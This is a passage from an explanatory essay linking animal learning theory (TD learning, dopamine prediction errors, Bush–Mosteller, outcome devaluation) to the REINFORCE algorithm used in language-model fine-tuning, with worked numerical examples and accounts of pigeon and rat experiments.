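The rule also can't explain why animals usually learn less about a tone that stops ten seconds before the food than about one that lasts until the food arrives, because it treats both tones simply as present. Dividing each trial into one-second steps doesn't solve the problem. *λ* would be zero in every second of tone without food, so the tone would lose strength as if no food were coming, even when it was only seconds away.

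### Learning a prediction from the next prediction

Sutton and Barto came to this problem through Harry Klopf, who got the US Air Force to fund research on learning machines at the University of Massachusetts. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that he wrote to Klopf after finding his work in a Stanford library, and that Klopf suggested he go to Massachusetts as a graduate student. Klopf was disappointed that machine learning researchers had turned to pattern recognition and forgotten about agents. He thought that each neuron adjusts its connections by its own version of the law of effect, and he stressed the order in which events reach the neuron. Sutton and Barto acknowledged his strong influence on their 1981 model of conditioning. In 1987 they substantially revised that model as the *temporal-difference* (TD) model.

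Sutton's idea was to correct each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. The correction depends on

*δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)*

A *state* is a situation that the learner can tell apart from others, such as "the light is on". *V(now)* is the *value* of the current state, the total future reward the learner predicts from there, and *V(next)* is the value of the state that follows. The reward received between the two is *r*. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *δ* is the prediction error, and the learner adds *δ* times a learning rate to *V(now)*.

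Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives the TD rule from the requirement that, if the values are correct, the value of a state must equal, on average, the reward on this step plus the discounted value of the next state. Gradient descent on the squared difference between the two gives the rule, much as it gave Widrow and Hoff theirs. However, the target here, *r + γV(next)*, is partly the learner's own estimate, whereas Adaline's operator supplied the right answer.

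Suppose a cue is followed by a delay and then by food worth 1, with *γ* = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The values of the cue and the delay both start at 0, and the trial ends with the food. On the first trial, going from the cue to the delay brings no reward and no change in prediction, so the cue's value stays at 0. The food then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the delay's value to 0.5. On the second trial, going from the cue to the delay gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the cue's value to 0.25 before the food arrives. The food then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the delay's value to 0.75.

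| Trial | Error on entering the delay | Cue's value afterwards | Error at the food | Delay's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

Both values approach 1. (If *γ* were 0.9, the delay's value would still approach 1, but the cue's would approach only 0.9.) Once they get there, the absence of food during the cue does not lower the cue's value, because the next state has the same value.

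The same arithmetic applies to the dog. When a light with a value of 1 follows the tone, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the tone gains value without any food. The light then loses value because no food follows it, and the tone eventually does too if the trials continue.

If a trial has only one step, *V(next)* is zero and the error becomes *r − V(now)*, which is the Rescorla–Wagner error with *r* in place of *λ*. When several signals are present, their weights add up to *V(now)*, so TD learning also produces blocking. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto present the model as another case in which psychology and engineering led to the same rule. They simulated blocking, second-order conditioning and gaps between the signal and the outcome.

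Sutton (1988) made an engineering case for TD methods that didn't depend on animal learning, arguing that they converge faster and predict better than conventional methods. He gave Samuel's checkers program as the earliest well-known example, since it used its evaluation of each position to correct its evaluation of the one before. Suppose such a program reaches an unfamiliar position, then one it has correctly evaluated as nearly lost, and then wins because its opponent blunders. A method that waits for the result will rate the unfamiliar position as good, whereas a TD method will rate it as bad, which is probably more accurate.

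The basic version of TD learning keeps some of the Rescorla–Wagner model's flaws, such as its failure to predict latent inhibition. The cue and food example also treats the delay as a single state that the animal can recognise. An animal waiting in silence has to keep track of how long ago the cue came, and the equation doesn't specify how.

### Value as conditioned reinforcement

On the second trial of the example, entering the delay produced an error of 0.5, and so did the food. Under the learning rule, reaching a valuable state works just like getting a reward, so a valuable state is in effect one of Skinner's conditioned reinforcers. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) point out in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* that the main mathematical models of animal learning from the 1970s and 1980s left out conditioned reinforcement, although animal trainers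 relied on it.

Suppose an animal has to perform several acts in the right order to reach food. Each correct act takes it one state further, and any mistake sends it back to the start. If the animal applies a Rescorla–Wagner rule to its acts, it will learn the last one, because food follows it directly, but the earlier acts will gain no more value than mistakes. Enquist and colleagues let each state acquire a conditioned value that approaches the total value of the state after it. After a few chance successes, the next-to-last state becomes reinforcing, then the one before that, until the correct first act is reinforced too.

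In one simulation by Enquist and colleagues, the learner came to pass up a small reward and wait for a bigger one, which many people would call self-control. They conclude that this kind of learning, together with inherited predispositions, may explain optimal behaviour in most non-human animals. The simulation shows that waiting doesn't require explicit planning, but it doesn't show how real animals learn to wait.

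### Why a prediction is not a decision

If a rat at a fork in a maze predicts a reward of 0.6 from where it is standing, it still doesn't know whether to turn left or right. It could choose the turn that leads to the more valuable place, but as Jensen's equations make explicit, state values alone aren't enough for this, because the rat must also know where each turn leads.

Values also depend on how the agent behaves. In Jensen's simulation, an agent on a grid gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for walking off a cliff, and loses 1 for every other step. Squares near the cliff, even those close to the goal, have low values if the agent moves at random, because it often falls, but high values if it follows the best route. An agent that only predicts values could get them all right without learning to avoid the cliff.

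Predictions can also produce behaviour directly, whatever its consequences. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, briefly lit a key on the wall and then gave pigeons food regardless of what they did. The birds started pecking the key, an effect called *autoshaping* because nobody had to shape the pecking. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked at least once in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Accidental reinforcement can't explain a bird's first peck, since there was no earlier peck to reinforce. Pecking didn't reliably develop when the food came before the light or the two came separately, so exposure to both wasn't enough.

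Accidental reinforcement might still explain why the birds kept pecking. Williams and Williams tested this in 1969 by cancelling the food whenever a bird pecked. The key lit up for six seconds, and grain followed only if the bird left the key alone. Lewon and Domjan report that ten birds trained this way from the start all began to peck, and nine of them kept it up. Other birds, which had previously received food after pecking, pecked only slightly less under the new rule and continued for more than 1,000 trials. (Fred Sheffield had invented this *omission test* for salivating dogs. One of them, Vicki, went on salivating over 800 trials in which it cost her the food.)

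Conditioned reinforcement was a possible way to save the operant explanation. In the experiment by Williams and Williams, a peck turned the light off. When a bird didn't peck, the light went off just as the food arrived, so the light going off might have become a reinforcer for pecking. In *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972), Schwartz removed this pairing by leaving the light on while the birds ate. For two of his four pigeons, he also left it on for the full six seconds when they pecked. All four still pecked, on 47 to 66 per cent of trials.

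A learner that only repeats rewarded actions should not keep pecking as these pigeons do. Suppose it pecks on half the trials and gets 0 for pecking and 1 for holding back, so its expected reward is 0.5. The surprise, or reward minus expected reward, is −0.5 after a peck and +0.5 after holding back, and both make pecking less likely next time. A language model should likewise learn to avoid a word if every answer containing it gets 0 and every other answer gets 1. The pigeons' behavior is easier to understand if the light makes them expect food, and expecting food makes them peck at whatever predicts it.

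In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same pigeons a red key, where pecking cancelled the food, and a white key, where pecking had no effect on the food. They matched how often food followed the two keys, and found that the birds were sensitive to losing food even though it didn't stop them pecking.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that Sanabria and colleagues later found much less persistent pecking with a slightly different procedure. Some pigeons learn to hold back, and some that can't will switch to a second lit key where pecking does no harm. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced these differences with a model that combines two kinds of learning. One part learns what each act leads to, which favours holding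 back, and the other draws the bird towards things that predict reward. The model gives the two parts different weights in different birds. Lesaint and colleagues set its parameters by hand, so the fit shows only that such a mixture could explain the results.

The omission test shows that Pavlovian learning can occur without operant reinforcement. Lewon and Domjan argue that nobody can design the reverse test. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever also sees the lever just before the food, so it can always learn that the lever predicts food.

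### The actor and the critic

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson described a program that learned to predict and to choose at the same time. It had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The only feedback it received was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, and the push that caused the failure might have come much earlier.

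The program has two parts. The *critic* learns the value of each state by the TD rule. The *actor* contains the policy, which here is the tendency to push left or right in each state. After every push, the critic calculates *δ* and uses it to correct its prediction. The actor uses the same *δ* to make that push more likely in the state where it was made if *δ* is positive, and less likely if *δ* is negative.

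For example, suppose failure is worth −1 and *γ* is 1. The critic values the current state at −0.2, the actor pushes left, and the critic values the new state at −0.6. The error is 0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, so the actor becomes less likely to push left in that state. The pole is still up, so a program that learned only from failure would have nothing to learn from yet. As the actor improves, the old predictions become too low, so the critic has to keep learning as well.

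The actor follows a rule very like Thorndike's law of effect, with *δ* in place of satisfaction. This change matters because Thorndike's law had no term for expectation, whereas the actor learns nothing from a success that the critic predicted. The actor can also learn from an improvement in its prospects before any reward arrives.

An agent can also choose well without a separate actor by learning a value for each action in each state, instead of one value for the state. This method is called *Q-learning*. Its inventor, Chris Watkins, recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* that he came to it by thinking of the actor–critic as one of a larger family of algorithms.

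The history that leads to language-model training therefore has two branches. The delta rule, the Rescorla–Wagner model and TD learning belong to *prediction*. They correct forecasts but don't choose actions. The law of effect belongs to *control*, in which the consequences of an action change how likely it is. The actor–critic joins the two branches by using forecast errors to train the choice of actions. REINFORCE, which underlies much of today's reward-based fine-tuning, belongs to control and can work without a critic. Some recent methods for language models again do without one.

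For the equation test, we need to compare fine-tuning with a rule for how animals change what they do. The Rescorla–Wagner rule describes how animals learn to predict events, so even an exact match with its error wouldn't show that a language model learns to answer as a rat learns to press a lever. People who trace language models back to Pavlov or to Rescorla and Wagner often overlook this difference between prediction and control.

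### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the TD error with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release dopamine in many parts of the brain. In one task, a monkey got juice for pressing a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped at about the time it was due.

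The error *δ* follows the same pattern. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so the value just before it is close to 0. Once the light has a value of 1, its appearance produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the expected juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and when it doesn't, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Jensen cites experiments in which artificially stimulating dopamine neurons strongly promoted learning. This is better evidence that the brain uses the signal to learn than a match between recordings and an equation, which can't show that by itself. The signal could still train something like a critic, something like an actor, or both, so whether dopamine directly trains an animal's choices is a separate question. Jensen also notes more recent challenges to the simple account, which have led some researchers to propose that dopamine also carries prediction errors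 about other things, such as movement.

In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed a more radical model, called ANCCR, in which the animal learns mainly by looking back from a reward to find what came before it, rather than by predicting forwards from a cue. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that dopamine, on this view, conveys a causal association instead of a prediction error.

Suppose a tone sounds 20 times in an hour and food comes 10 times, always after a tone. A tone precedes 100 per cent of the feedings (the backward probability), and food follows 50 per cent of the tones (the forward probability). An animal that has stored the backward probability can use Bayes' rule to work out the forward one, multiplying it by 10/20, the number of feedings divided by the number of tones.

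*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the dopamine response to reward grows with repeated experience. This fits the standard account particularly poorly, because the prediction error for a completely unexpected reward should be largest the first time and might then shrink as the animal gets used to being rewarded in that place.

The same paper reports that the time between rewards controls how fast animals learn and how fast their dopamine responses change. ANCCR derives this from its use of Bayes' rule, whereas nothing in the basic TD rule changes the learning rate when rewards are further apart. With the paper's best-fitting parameters, the learning rate is about 0.012 if rewards are 300 of the model's time steps apart, and about 0.113 if they are 3,000 apart. The simulations had to add a fixed response to reward to match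 the dopamine response to the very first reward, which was already fairly high.

Qian and colleagues tested whether animals learn by looking forward from a cue to the reward or back from the reward to what came before it. Suppose that food follows a tone ten times, and we add ten more feedings, either without warning or after a light. In both cases the tone now comes before half of all the food, so an animal that looks back should lose the same amount of its response to the tone. In a TD model, food without warning gives value to the experimental box, which leaves less for the tone to predict, whereas the light predicts the food that follows it. Qian and colleagues found that food without warning weakened the response to the tone more, which favours looking forward.

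*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls their conclusion premature. If animals treat the tone and the light as partly the same signal, every feeding in the second arrangement still follows a signal, which could protect the response to the tone. Animals do sometimes generalise between cues that lead to the same reward, but the defence works only if they generalised enough in this experiment.

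As of 2026, the challenge is serious but hasn't replaced the TD account. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes the evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal resembling a reward prediction error as strong, but adds that dopamine differs between pathways and carries other information as well. If ANCCR turned out to be right, dopamine would no longer be the best-known example of a TD error in the brain, or the most famous biological counterpart to the "surprise" in fine-tuning. The omission test would still separate prediction from control, because it relies on pigeons' behavior and not on any theory of dopamine.

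## 1951–2000: From reward-driven automata to REINFORCE

In 1951, Robert Bush, a physicist who had moved into psychology, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published a model in which learning directly changes the probability that an animal responds. A rat at one end of a runway either runs to the other end within a set time or doesn't, and each trial moves the probability of a run, *p*, up or down. The later Rescorla–Wagner and TD rules instead change what a learner expects. *Estes' Statistical Learning Theory* counts Bush and Mosteller's two 1951 articles among the work that set the tone of mathematical learning theory for the next decade.

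### Response probability as the thing learned

Coufal (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model for Simple Learning*, restates their equation as

*new p = p + a(1 − p) − bp*

The constant *a* measures whatever encourages the response on that trial, such as food at the end of the runway, and *b* measures whatever discourages it, such as a shock or the effort of running. Both lie between 0 and 1. Each trial raises *p* by a fraction *a* of the largest possible increase, 1 − *p*, and lowers it by a fraction *b* of the largest possible decrease, *p*.

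If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0, a rat whose probability of running, *p*, starts at 0.5 goes to 0.6 and then 0.68. If the experimenter then takes the food away, so that *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.1, *p* falls by a tenth of its current value on each trial, which is how the model describes extinction. If both constants apply on every trial, *p* settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is two-thirds when *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, so a rat that always finds food may still not always run.

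In Bush and Mosteller's model, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the steps get smaller as learning goes on. They shrink because a response that is already likely has little room to become likelier, not because the animal has come to expect the outcome. Suppose a rat presses a lever on 95 per cent of trials and gets food for one press in ten. Each pellet should surprise the rat, but it can hardly raise *p*, the probability of a press.

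In *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, Bush and Mosteller (1953) applied the model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs in avoidance training, and people learning words or choosing between two options. Psychologists hoped to infer something about the learner from the model's constants. In *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, Flood (1952) compared such constants to an object's mass or hardness, and imagined measuring a rat and a man in the same experiment, much as one can weigh both on the same scales. He wanted to see whether the constants stayed the same when the experiment changed, but conceded that if they didn't, some combination of them might, so "one can never reject the model."

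### Matchboxes and the credit-assignment problem

In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network of artificial neurons that learned by trial and error, but they soon turned to pattern recognition, a shift that Klopf later complained about. In the early 1960s Donald Michie used about 300 matchboxes to build a noughts-and-crosses player that also learned by trial and error.

Michie's machine had a box of coloured beads for each position it could face, with one colour for each available move. An operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and played the matching move. After a win, the operator returned each drawn bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one more, and after a loss, the operator left the drawn beads out of the boxes.

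Suppose a box has four beads in each of three colours, so each move has a probability of 4/12, or 33 per cent. A win raises the chosen move's probability to 7/15, or 47 per cent, and a loss lowers it to 3/11, or 27 per cent. The beads are a policy in the sense defined earlier, and counting them gives the probability of each move.

The operator treated every move in a won game alike, including any blunder that the opponent failed to punish. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, called this general difficulty the *credit-assignment problem*. A game of chess involves a vast number of decisions but has only one result, so how much of the credit should each decision get? Michie's machine relied mainly on repetition. A bad move sometimes occurs in a won game, but over many games it should occur more often in lost ones. (He also put fewer beads in the boxes for later moves,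 so the same three beads changed those boxes more.)

### Reward–inaction

Engineers studied an even simpler learner, the *learning automaton*. It has a probability for each of a few actions, picks one at random, and gets back a success or a failure. With two actions, acting and not acting, *p* can stand for the probability of acting. The *linear reward–inaction* rule changes it as follows:

- If the automaton acts and gets a reward, *p* rises by *ρ*(1 − *p*).
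- If it doesn't act and gets a reward, *p* falls by *ρp*.
- If it gets no reward, *p* stays the same. (This is the "inaction" in the name.)

The learning rate *ρ* replaces Bush and Mosteller's *a*, and *b* has no counterpart. A failure leaves the automaton unchanged, whereas in the related *reward–penalty* rule it makes the failed action less likely.

These rules work reasonably well, but the sizes of their steps need a justification. Bush and Mosteller had made each new probability a linear function of the old one to keep the mathematics simple. Ronald Williams, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, instead started from the goal of raising the expected reward and derived the rule from it.

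### Deriving REINFORCE

Consider a learner in a single situation *s*. It picks action *a* with probability *π(a|s)*, which depends on its weights *θ*. Let *R(a)* be the average reward for action *a* in this situation. The expected reward is each action's average reward times the action's probability, added up over all the actions:

*J = Σ π(a|s) R(a)*

To increase *J*, we need to know how it changes when the weights change. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and a reader who thinks of a single weight can treat it as an ordinary derivative. The weights affect the probabilities but not the reward for a given action, so

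*∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a|s)*

The learner can't calculate this sum, because it would have to know the reward for every action, and it finds out only about the one it takes. School calculus offers a way round this. The derivative of log *f* is the derivative of *f* divided by *f*, which means that

*∇π(a|s) = π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)*

Putting this into the sum gives

*∇J = Σ π(a|s) R(a) ∇log π(a|s)*

Now each term is multiplied by the probability of its action, so the sum is an average over the actions the learner takes, which we can estimate from samples. The learner takes one action, gets a reward *r*, and calculates *r*∇log *π(a|s)*. A single estimate may be badly wrong, but the average over many trials approaches the true gradient.

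We can also subtract a *baseline* *b* from the reward without changing this average. The baseline contributes

*Σ π(a|s) b ∇log π(a|s) = b Σ ∇π(a|s) = b ∇(1) = 0*

This is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their total never changes. The argument requires that *b* not depend on the action just taken, since otherwise we couldn't move it outside the sum. It may depend on the situation or on earlier rewards. With a learning rate *α*, the rule is

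*Δθ = α(r − b)∇log π(a|s)*

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called the update rule REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility." The nonnegative factor, *α*, sets the size of the step. The offset reinforcement, *r − b*, determines whether the action becomes more or less likely, and by how much.

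The characteristic eligibility is ∇log *π(a|s)*, the direction in which to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely. The logarithm also corrects for how often the learner tries each action. An action with probability 0.1 comes up a fifth as often as one with probability 0.5, but since ∇log *π* is ∇*π* divided by *π*, the same ∇*π* counts five times as much each time the rarer action occurs.

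If the baseline *b* is the expected reward, REINFORCE has the familiar form of learning rate times surprise times responsibility. But the derivation also holds if *b* is zero, and the rule then has no term for surprise. Prediction error is therefore an optional part of REINFORCE, although people often treat it as the core of the resemblance to animal learning.

### The reward–inaction rule as a special case

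We can now apply REINFORCE to the two-action automaton. Let *y* be 1 if it acts and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of what it did is *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second. The derivative of log *p* is 1/*p*, and the derivative of log(1 − *p*) is −1/(1 − *p*). One expression covers both:

*(y − p) / (p(1 − p))*

Williams sets the baseline to zero and the learning rate to *ρp*(1 − *p*). The denominator then cancels, which leaves

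*Δp = ρr(y − p)*

If *r* can only be 0 or 1, this is exactly the reward–inaction rule. When the automaton acts and gets a reward, *p* rises by *ρ*(1 − *p*), which matches the term that increases *p* in Bush and Mosteller's equation.

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *ρ* is 0.1. Acting brings a reward 80 per cent of the time, and not acting brings one 20 per cent of the time.

| What happens | Probability | Change in *p* |
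|---|---|---|
| Acts, reward | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.08 |
| Acts, no reward | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |
| Doesn't act, reward | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.02 |
| Doesn't act, no reward | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 |

The expected change in *p* is 0.16 × 0.08 − 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0096. The automaton is rewarded as often for acting as for not acting, but the step up is four times as large as the step down. The gradient gives the same result. Expected reward is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so its slope is 0.6. Multiplying that slope by the learning rate of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016 gives 0.0096.

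At least in this case, a rule that psychologists wrote to describe rats is identical to one derived from maximising reward. This is probably the best evidence for the equation test. But the match depends on an unusual learning rate and on changing *p* directly, whereas training a neural network changes its weights, which then determine the probability.

For a unit that turns its weighted inputs *x* into a probability by the usual S-shaped curve, called the logistic function, Williams shows that REINFORCE becomes

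*Δw = α(r − b)(y − p)x*

The Widrow–Hoff rule changes each weight in proportion to the correct answer minus the output, times the input *x*. REINFORCE replaces the correct answer with *y*, the action the unit happened to take, and the reward determines whether the unit moves towards that action or away from it, so the unit can learn from the reward without being given the correct answer.

The two versions can behave very differently when a response is rare. Suppose a response has a probability of 1 per cent, happens once and earns a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline. Under reward–inaction, its probability rises to about 11 per cent. If REINFORCE instead changes the weight on a single input fixed at 1, the probability rises only to about 1.1 per cent. Language models learn by changing weights, so even if animals followed Bush and Mosteller's rule perfectly, their learning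 would match fine-tuning less closely than the algebra suggests.

The weights version extends easily to large networks. Many networks calculate their probabilities without randomness and only pick the output at random, as a language model does when it picks a token. Williams shows that in these networks *backpropagation*, the standard method for finding how each weight affects a network's output, can calculate ∇log *π* for every weight.

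### What the baseline changes

A baseline can greatly affect individual changes in *p* without affecting the average change. Suppose acting always earns 1 and not acting always earns 0.5, again with *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.1. The table uses *Δp = ρ(r − b)(y − p)* to compare a baseline of zero with one of 0.75.

| What the learner does | Change with *b* = 0 | Change with *b* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts (20% of trials) | +0.08 | +0.02 |
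| Doesn't act (80% of trials) | −0.01 | +0.005 |
| Average | +0.008 | +0.008 |

Without the baseline, the learner's probability of acting falls on four trials out of five, even though acting is the better choice. Occasional large increases have to make up for many small decreases. With the baseline, both outcomes raise the probability of acting.

Without a baseline, the learner can stop acting permanently, even though acting brings the larger reward. Each time it doesn't act, *p* falls by 5 per cent, so it acts less often and has fewer chances to learn from that reward. In this example, there is about a 1.5 per cent chance that it never acts again. Williams compares such behaviour to a random walk between two barriers, in which the walker drifts towards one barrier but may still get stuck at the other. Any baseline between the two rewards avoids this problem here.

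In practice, the usual baseline is a running average of past rewards. After each trial, the average moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

*new b = b + γ(r − b)*

Here *γ* is the step size. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a single signal that is always present. Such a learner therefore uses one rule to predict rewards and another to change its behaviour based on the prediction error, as the actor–critic does. Williams cites Sutton's 1984 simulations, in which REINFORCE with such a baseline did better than all the other methods tried. He also admits that his theory gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another, and that nobody had proved in general what these methods converge to.

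### From one action to a sequence

Most tasks require several actions before any reward arrives. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product. It multiplies the probability of each action under the policy by the probability of each new situation that follows. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithm of this probability is

*Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + terms for the environment*

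The subscript *t* numbers the steps. The learner's weights don't affect how the environment responds to a given action, so the environment's terms vanish when we take the gradient. The learner can therefore improve its policy without knowing how its environment works. If it gets a single reward *r* at the end, the rule becomes

*Δθ = α(r − b) Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)*

Williams calls this *episodic REINFORCE*. The learner keeps only a running total for each weight and multiplies it by *r − b* once the reward arrives. Every action gets the same multiplier, whether it helped or not, just as every matchbox used in a won game got three extra beads. Williams found the ordinary version generally very slow even when it worked, and the episodic version even slower.

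If rewards arrive along the way, the learner can do better by crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it, because an action can't affect earlier rewards. Suppose a learner collects 5 points and then makes a choice that loses 1. Episodic REINFORCE without a baseline weights that choice by the total reward of 4, which makes the mistake more likely. Weighting it by −1, the reward that came after it, would make more sense.

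The *policy gradient theorem*, which Sutton and three colleagues published in 2000, puts this in a general form. Let *Q(s, a)* be the total future reward that the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. Then

*∇J = average of Σ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)*

where the average is over the sequences that the policy produces. Changing the policy also changes which situations the learner gets into, so one might expect to need another term for that. The theorem shows that one doesn't, for the same reason that the environment's terms vanished above.

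The learner still has to estimate *Q*, either by training a critic or by using the rewards that actually followed each action. But if the only reward comes at the end, the total reward that follows is the same for every action in the sequence, so a learner without a critic again gives them all equal credit.

### A finding about cats and a consequence of algebra

Thorndike's cats could have behaved in ways that contradicted the law of effect, and later experiments did change his mind about punishment. With REINFORCE, we can work out the corresponding result on paper. For a small step, the change in log *π(a|s)* is approximately ∇log *π(a|s)* times the change in the weights, or

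*α(r − b) |∇log π(a|s)|²*

Because the squared gradient can't be negative, an action that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely in that situation, and an action that earns less becomes less likely. If the gradient is zero, nothing changes. This result follows from the choice of update rule and is very close to Thorndike's two-sided law of 1911.

If a programmer found that a well-rewarded answer had become less likely, they would naturally look for a bug, a step that was too large, or a change made for another prompt that had shifted the same weights, rather than conclude that the law of effect is false for language models. The programmer also chooses *α*, whereas Flood wanted to measure a rat's learning constants.

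REINFORCE is designed to make rewarded actions more likely, so the tendency of a model trained with it to repeat them is neither a discovery nor evidence that the model learns as an animal does. Whether anything in a rat's brain changes by a similar rule remains an open empirical question.

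## 1981–2026: Do animals learn by policy gradient?

If a rat learned to press a lever by REINFORCE, each pellet would make pressing more likely, but the rat would keep no record of what pressing had produced. Thorndike believed much the same about his cats. If he was right, an animal should keep working for a food that has since made it sick, at least for a while. In 1981, two psychologists at Cambridge reported testing this prediction on rats.

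### Making the food disgusting

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Nelson (2006) reports in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that the rats earned 50 rewards at one press each and another 50 at about nine presses each, so they pressed roughly 500 times.

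The experimenters then made the experimental group averse to the food they had pressed for, and the control group averse to the free food. They did this with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A rat that falls ill after eating something tends to avoid it. Finally, the experimenters let all the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. The experimental group pressed less than the control group. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

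The test depends on withholding the food. If pressing had still produced food, the rats could have learned to stop because each press now had an unpleasant result, as Thorndike's 1911 law of effect predicts. With no food delivered, both groups had the same experience at the lever.

Suppose that training left every rat with a 60 per cent chance of pressing the lever in any ten seconds. REINFORCE changes this probability only when a rat acts at the lever and something follows, so an illness after a meal does not affect it. Both groups should therefore start the test at 60 per cent, and unrewarded presses should then affect them equally. If the experimental group presses less, it must have learned something about which food the lever produced.

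A general dislike of the experiment can't explain the result, because the control rats had also been ill. When the rats could again earn food by pressing, the two aversions proved about equally strong. In one of the two experiments, the rats had received the two foods in strict alternation within each session, so the box should have reminded them of both foods about equally.

Q-learning, which stores a value for each action, has just as much trouble explaining the result. If the stored value of pressing is 0.8, it stays at 0.8 until the rat presses and gets the food it now dislikes. A learner can pass the test if it knows that pressing produces this food and can look up what the food is currently worth. Outcome devaluation therefore gives no reason to prefer value learning to policy learning.

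Researchers disagree somewhat about how a rat learns the food's new value. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe earlier experiments in which rats that had been ill once after drinking sucrose pressed a lever less only if they then tasted the sucrose again. Rescorla, however, had found that lever pressing dropped even when the rats did not taste it again.

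To reconcile these results, Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose solution. Half the rats got the injection immediately afterwards, and the rest got it six hours later, which doesn't put rats off the sucrose. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less but the first just as much. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sucrose again reduced the first action but not the second.

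They concluded that an act close to the reward depends on a Pavlovian expectation of the reward, while an earlier act depends on what the animal has learned by tasting it. Some of the drop in a devaluation test may therefore depend little on knowing what pressing produces. But on either account the rat has learned something about the food, which a policy alone does not contain.

### Goal-directed actions and habits

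Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if the animal does it because it knows what the action produces and currently wants that outcome. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Rats seem capable of both. In an experiment Adams reported in 1980, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets still pressed a lever as much as other rats while pressing produced no pellets. They pressed less once it produced pellets again, which showed that the aversion had worked.

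In 1982 Adams tested whether practice makes the difference. Nelson describes several of his conditions:

| Training | Presses, roughly | Did the aversion reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one for each press | 100 | Yes |
| 500 rewards, one for each press | 500 | No |
| 100 rewards over 2 days | 500 | Yes |
| 100 rewards over 10 days | 500 | No |
| 100 rewards, plus nine sessions of free food with the lever withdrawn | 550 | No |

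In the first two rows, *overtraining* seems to turn a goal-directed action into a habit. An overtrained rat behaves in this test as a policy-gradient learner would.

The other rows make it less likely that REINFORCE explains how habits form. REINFORCE strengthens pressing only when the rat presses, so free food given when there is no lever shouldn't matter. But this free food made the rats in the last row insensitive to the aversion, while rats with the same number of rewarded presses and no extra food stayed goal-directed. REINFORCE also has no term for the number of days over which the rat spreads its presses.

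Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that the reward schedule also matters. Rats remained goal-directed on ratio schedules, where food depends on the number of presses, but not on interval schedules, where it depends mainly on the passage of time. The researchers matched groups for the chance that a press produced food and for the time between rewards, and neither seemed to explain the difference. A rat that presses twice as fast gets food twice as often on a ratio schedule but gains very little on an interval schedule, where it therefore has less reason to connect its pressing with the food.

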